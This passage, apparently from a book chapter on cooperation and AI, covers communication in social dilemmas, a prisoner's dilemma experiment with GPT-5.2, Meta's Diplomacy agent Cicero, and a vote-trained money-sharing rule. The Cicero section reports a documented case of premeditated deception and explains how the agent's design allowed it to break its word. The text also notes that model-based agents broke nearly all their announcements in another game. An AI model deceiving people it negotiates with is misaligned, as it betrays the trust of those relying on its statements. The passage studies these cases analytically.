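Dawes called such experiments "lousy simulations" of the dilemmas that most concern people, which can involve millions who will never talk to one another. Researchers have since run them in other settings. Hoenow and Pourviseh (2024), in *Intragroup communication in social dilemmas*, ran a public-good game with 216 villagers from small communities because it was still largely unclear why communication has the effect it does.

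Elinor Ostrom won a Nobel prize in economics for studying communities that manage their own shared resources. Pavitt describes one of her cases, a group of Spanish farmers whose written rules for sharing water date from 1435 and record a practice from before 1238. Groups like this sustain fisheries, pastures and forests without government oversight, but their members usually watch one another and enforce limits on use. Their success is therefore evidence for communication combined with monitoring and sanctions, and we can infer little from it about cheap talk alone.

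### Talking to a machine

When people play a game once and cannot talk, they tend to cooperate less with a machine than with another person, an effect psychologists call the machine penalty. They expect the machine to cooperate as often as a person would, but they exploit it more and feel less guilty about it.

Communication can increase cooperation between people and machines. In 2018 Jacob Crandall and colleagues paired people with a learning algorithm that could send ready-made messages about its intentions, its offers and its reactions to the last round. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) reports that these messages roughly doubled mutual cooperation, bringing it close to the level between two people. The algorithm could not converse freely, so the effect did not require fluent language.

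Anwar and Georgalos tested free conversation with a language model. In their experiment, 234 participants played seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas, mostly against GPT-5.2 and otherwise against another participant. Mutual cooperation earned each player 30 points and mutual defection 17. A player who defected against a cooperator got 37, and the cooperator got nothing. After each round the game continued with probability 0.8, so it lasted five rounds on average. Participants knew whether their partner was an AI, and the model started each game with no memory of earlier ones.

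| Partner and chat | Participant cooperates | Both cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no chat | 49% | 45% |
| GPT-5.2, chat before the first round | 84% | 81% |
| GPT-5.2, chat before every round | 85% | 83% |
| Another person, chat before every round | 76% | 69% |

One conversation with GPT-5.2 was enough, but in an earlier experiment with the same payoffs, Dvorak and Fehrler found that pairs of people gained more from continuing to talk. Their cooperation rate was 26% without chat, 79% with chat beforehand and 90% with chat in every round. Cooperation rates in the two experiments are not comparable, because each player in the earlier one saw the other's move wrongly 10% of the time. But it makes sense that continued talk helped pairs of people more, since it lets people repair cooperation after a defection, and GPT-5.2 seldom defected first. When cooperation with it broke down, the person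 had defected first in at least 81% of cases in every condition, and in nearly all cases without chat.

The participants had a selfish reason to cooperate. GPT-5.2 mostly played something like tit-for-tat, against which steady cooperation earns an average of 150 points per game and steady defection only 105. A player who thinks the partner will either always defect or cooperate until betrayed does better by also cooperating until betrayed, provided the second possibility is more than about 27% likely. The conversation therefore only had to give people moderate confidence in their partner, as in a stag hunt. In the game of Dawes and colleagues, cooperating could not have earned a player more money than defecting, however confident they were in the others.

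People cooperated 8 points more with GPT-5.2 than with another person when they could chat before every round. This gap narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051) and shrank to 3 points in the last three games. The two conditions with AI chat took place at Lancaster and the other two at Birmingham, and chat with the AI lasted up to 120 seconds, compared with 40 seconds between people. These differences in site and chat length could account for the 8-point gap, but probably not for a rise of 35 points. A safer conclusion is that the experiment found no machine penalty once people could talk.

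The experiment provides less evidence about whether people feel bound by promises to a machine. Anwar and Georgalos report that players kept 94–98% of their offers to cooperate if the other player did, but carried out only half of their threats to punish. These figures combine messages from people and from GPT-5.2, and the model wrote nearly all of the relevant ones. With chat before every round, people made only about 14 of roughly 560 threats. The figures therefore mainly describe GPT-5.2, which often failed to punish a defection after threatening to do so, although it almost always punished defections when there was no chat.

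The same caution applies to the finding that people reciprocate with other people but cooperate unconditionally with the AI. Reciprocity and unconditional cooperation lead to the same moves until somebody defects, and only 16% of rounds with the AI in the every-round condition came after a defection.

GPT-5.2 was also an unusually reliable partner here. In the Diner's Dilemma of the previous section, agents based on the same model broke nearly all their announcements. People paired with such agents might learn to ignore their announcements. In other research, people already believed individual AI-generated promises less than human ones, although overall trust was similar because the AI made promises more often.

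### Negotiating in Diplomacy

The board game Diplomacy is a harder test, because an agent also has to decide whom to cooperate with. Seven players each control one of the great powers of Europe before the First World War. They negotiate in private, write their orders in secret and reveal them all at once. Players need allies to make progress, but nothing enforces an alliance, and helping an ally can create a dangerous rival.

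In November 2022 researchers at Meta published Cicero, an agent that played this game with people in ordinary English. It first predicted each player's moves from the board and the conversations so far. It then planned its own moves by balancing two aims, winning and playing as a person might. Let τ(a) be the probability that a human player in its position would choose action a, and Q(a) the expected value of that action. Cicero's planning method gives each action a probability proportional to

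τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ),

where a larger λ keeps the agent closer to human play. Suppose that people would support an ally 80% of the time and attack 20% of the time, and that supporting is worth 0.5 and attacking 0.6. With λ at 0.1, the agent attacks with probability 0.40. With λ at 0.05, it attacks with probability 0.65.

Staying close to human play also helped to keep Cicero from adopting conventions that no human ally would recognise.

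A language model then wrote the messages. Its input included the moves that Cicero planned for itself and the moves it was trying to get the recipient to make, so that the messages would match the plan. Other programs removed messages that were nonsensical, contradicted the plan or gave away too much. Cicero updated its plan as the conversation continued.

Cicero averaged a score of 25.8% over 40 games in an anonymous online league, while its 82 human opponents averaged 12.4%. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

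Meta's researchers described Cicero as largely honest and helpful to the people it talked to. Peter Park and colleagues disputed this in a 2024 survey of AI deception. As an example of premeditated deception, they describe a game in which Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to attack England in the North Sea. Cicero then assured England of its support there, and told Germany once England believed this.

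Cicero's design explains how both descriptions could arise. Basing a message on the current plan prevents some lies, but it does not commit the agent to that plan. Cicero could truthfully announce a move, then find a better one and break its word. It could also keep quiet about an attack. Its planning accounted for how a message might affect moves in the current turn, but not how a broken promise might damage a relationship later. It therefore lacked one of the main theoretical reasons for a selfish player to stay honest.

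The league results do not show how much Cicero's conversation contributed to its success. Meta had also built agents for a version of Diplomacy without messages, and these beat strong human players by planning alone. In 2024 Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues had people play about two dozen more games with Cicero. It still usually outplayed them, but it was less persuasive than the human players and worse at deception. The researchers concluded that it relied mainly on strategy. Cicero is good evidence that a machine can find allies among people and win in a mixed-motive game, but weaker evidence that it did so by negotiating well.

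### Letting people vote on the objective

Cicero pursued its own score, but an AI that distributes resources within a group needs a collective objective. In 2022 Raphael Köster and colleagues at DeepMind trained an AI to find a rule for sharing money that people would vote for, so that they would not have to choose a welfare function themselves.

Groups of four people played an investment game in which some started each round with more coins than others. Whatever they put into a common fund grew by 60%, and a rule then divided the fund. Suppose one player has 10 coins and invests 5, while the other three have 2 coins each and invest everything. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6. Three simple rules would divide it as follows:

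| Rule | Richer player | Each poorer player |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| In proportion to coins invested | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| In proportion to the fraction of one's own coins invested | 2.5 | 5.0 |

The researchers first recorded how people played and voted under different rules. They built simulated players that imitated this behaviour, and trained a neural network to divide the fund so as to win their votes. New groups of people then played under the network's rule and under one of the three simple rules, and voted for the one they preferred. The network's rule won a majority against each simple rule. It paid people mainly according to the fraction of their own coins they had invested, and gave very little to those who had invested less than about half.

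A vote records only which rule each person prefers, so nobody has to put different people's rewards on a common scale. With only two rules on the ballot, voters also have no reason to misstate their preference.

A drawback of voting is that it does not measure how much each person stands to gain or lose. A rule that gives three players one extra coin each and takes ten from the fourth would win by three votes to one. Köster and colleagues acknowledged this danger of a tyranny of the majority. The result also depends on who is in the group. In the earlier example, three of the four voters are poor, and a group with three rich members might choose differently.

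Nor does a majority always have a consistent favourite. Suppose three agents vote on how to divide 12 coins:

| Division | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 0 | 5 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 7 |

Agents 1 and 3 prefer B to A, agents 2 and 3 prefer C to B, and agents 1 and 2 prefer A to C. Whichever division the group adopts, two members would vote to replace it. The outcome depends on which proposals are voted on, and in what order. A system trained to win votes therefore still needs somebody to decide who may vote, which options they compare and what protection the losing side receives.
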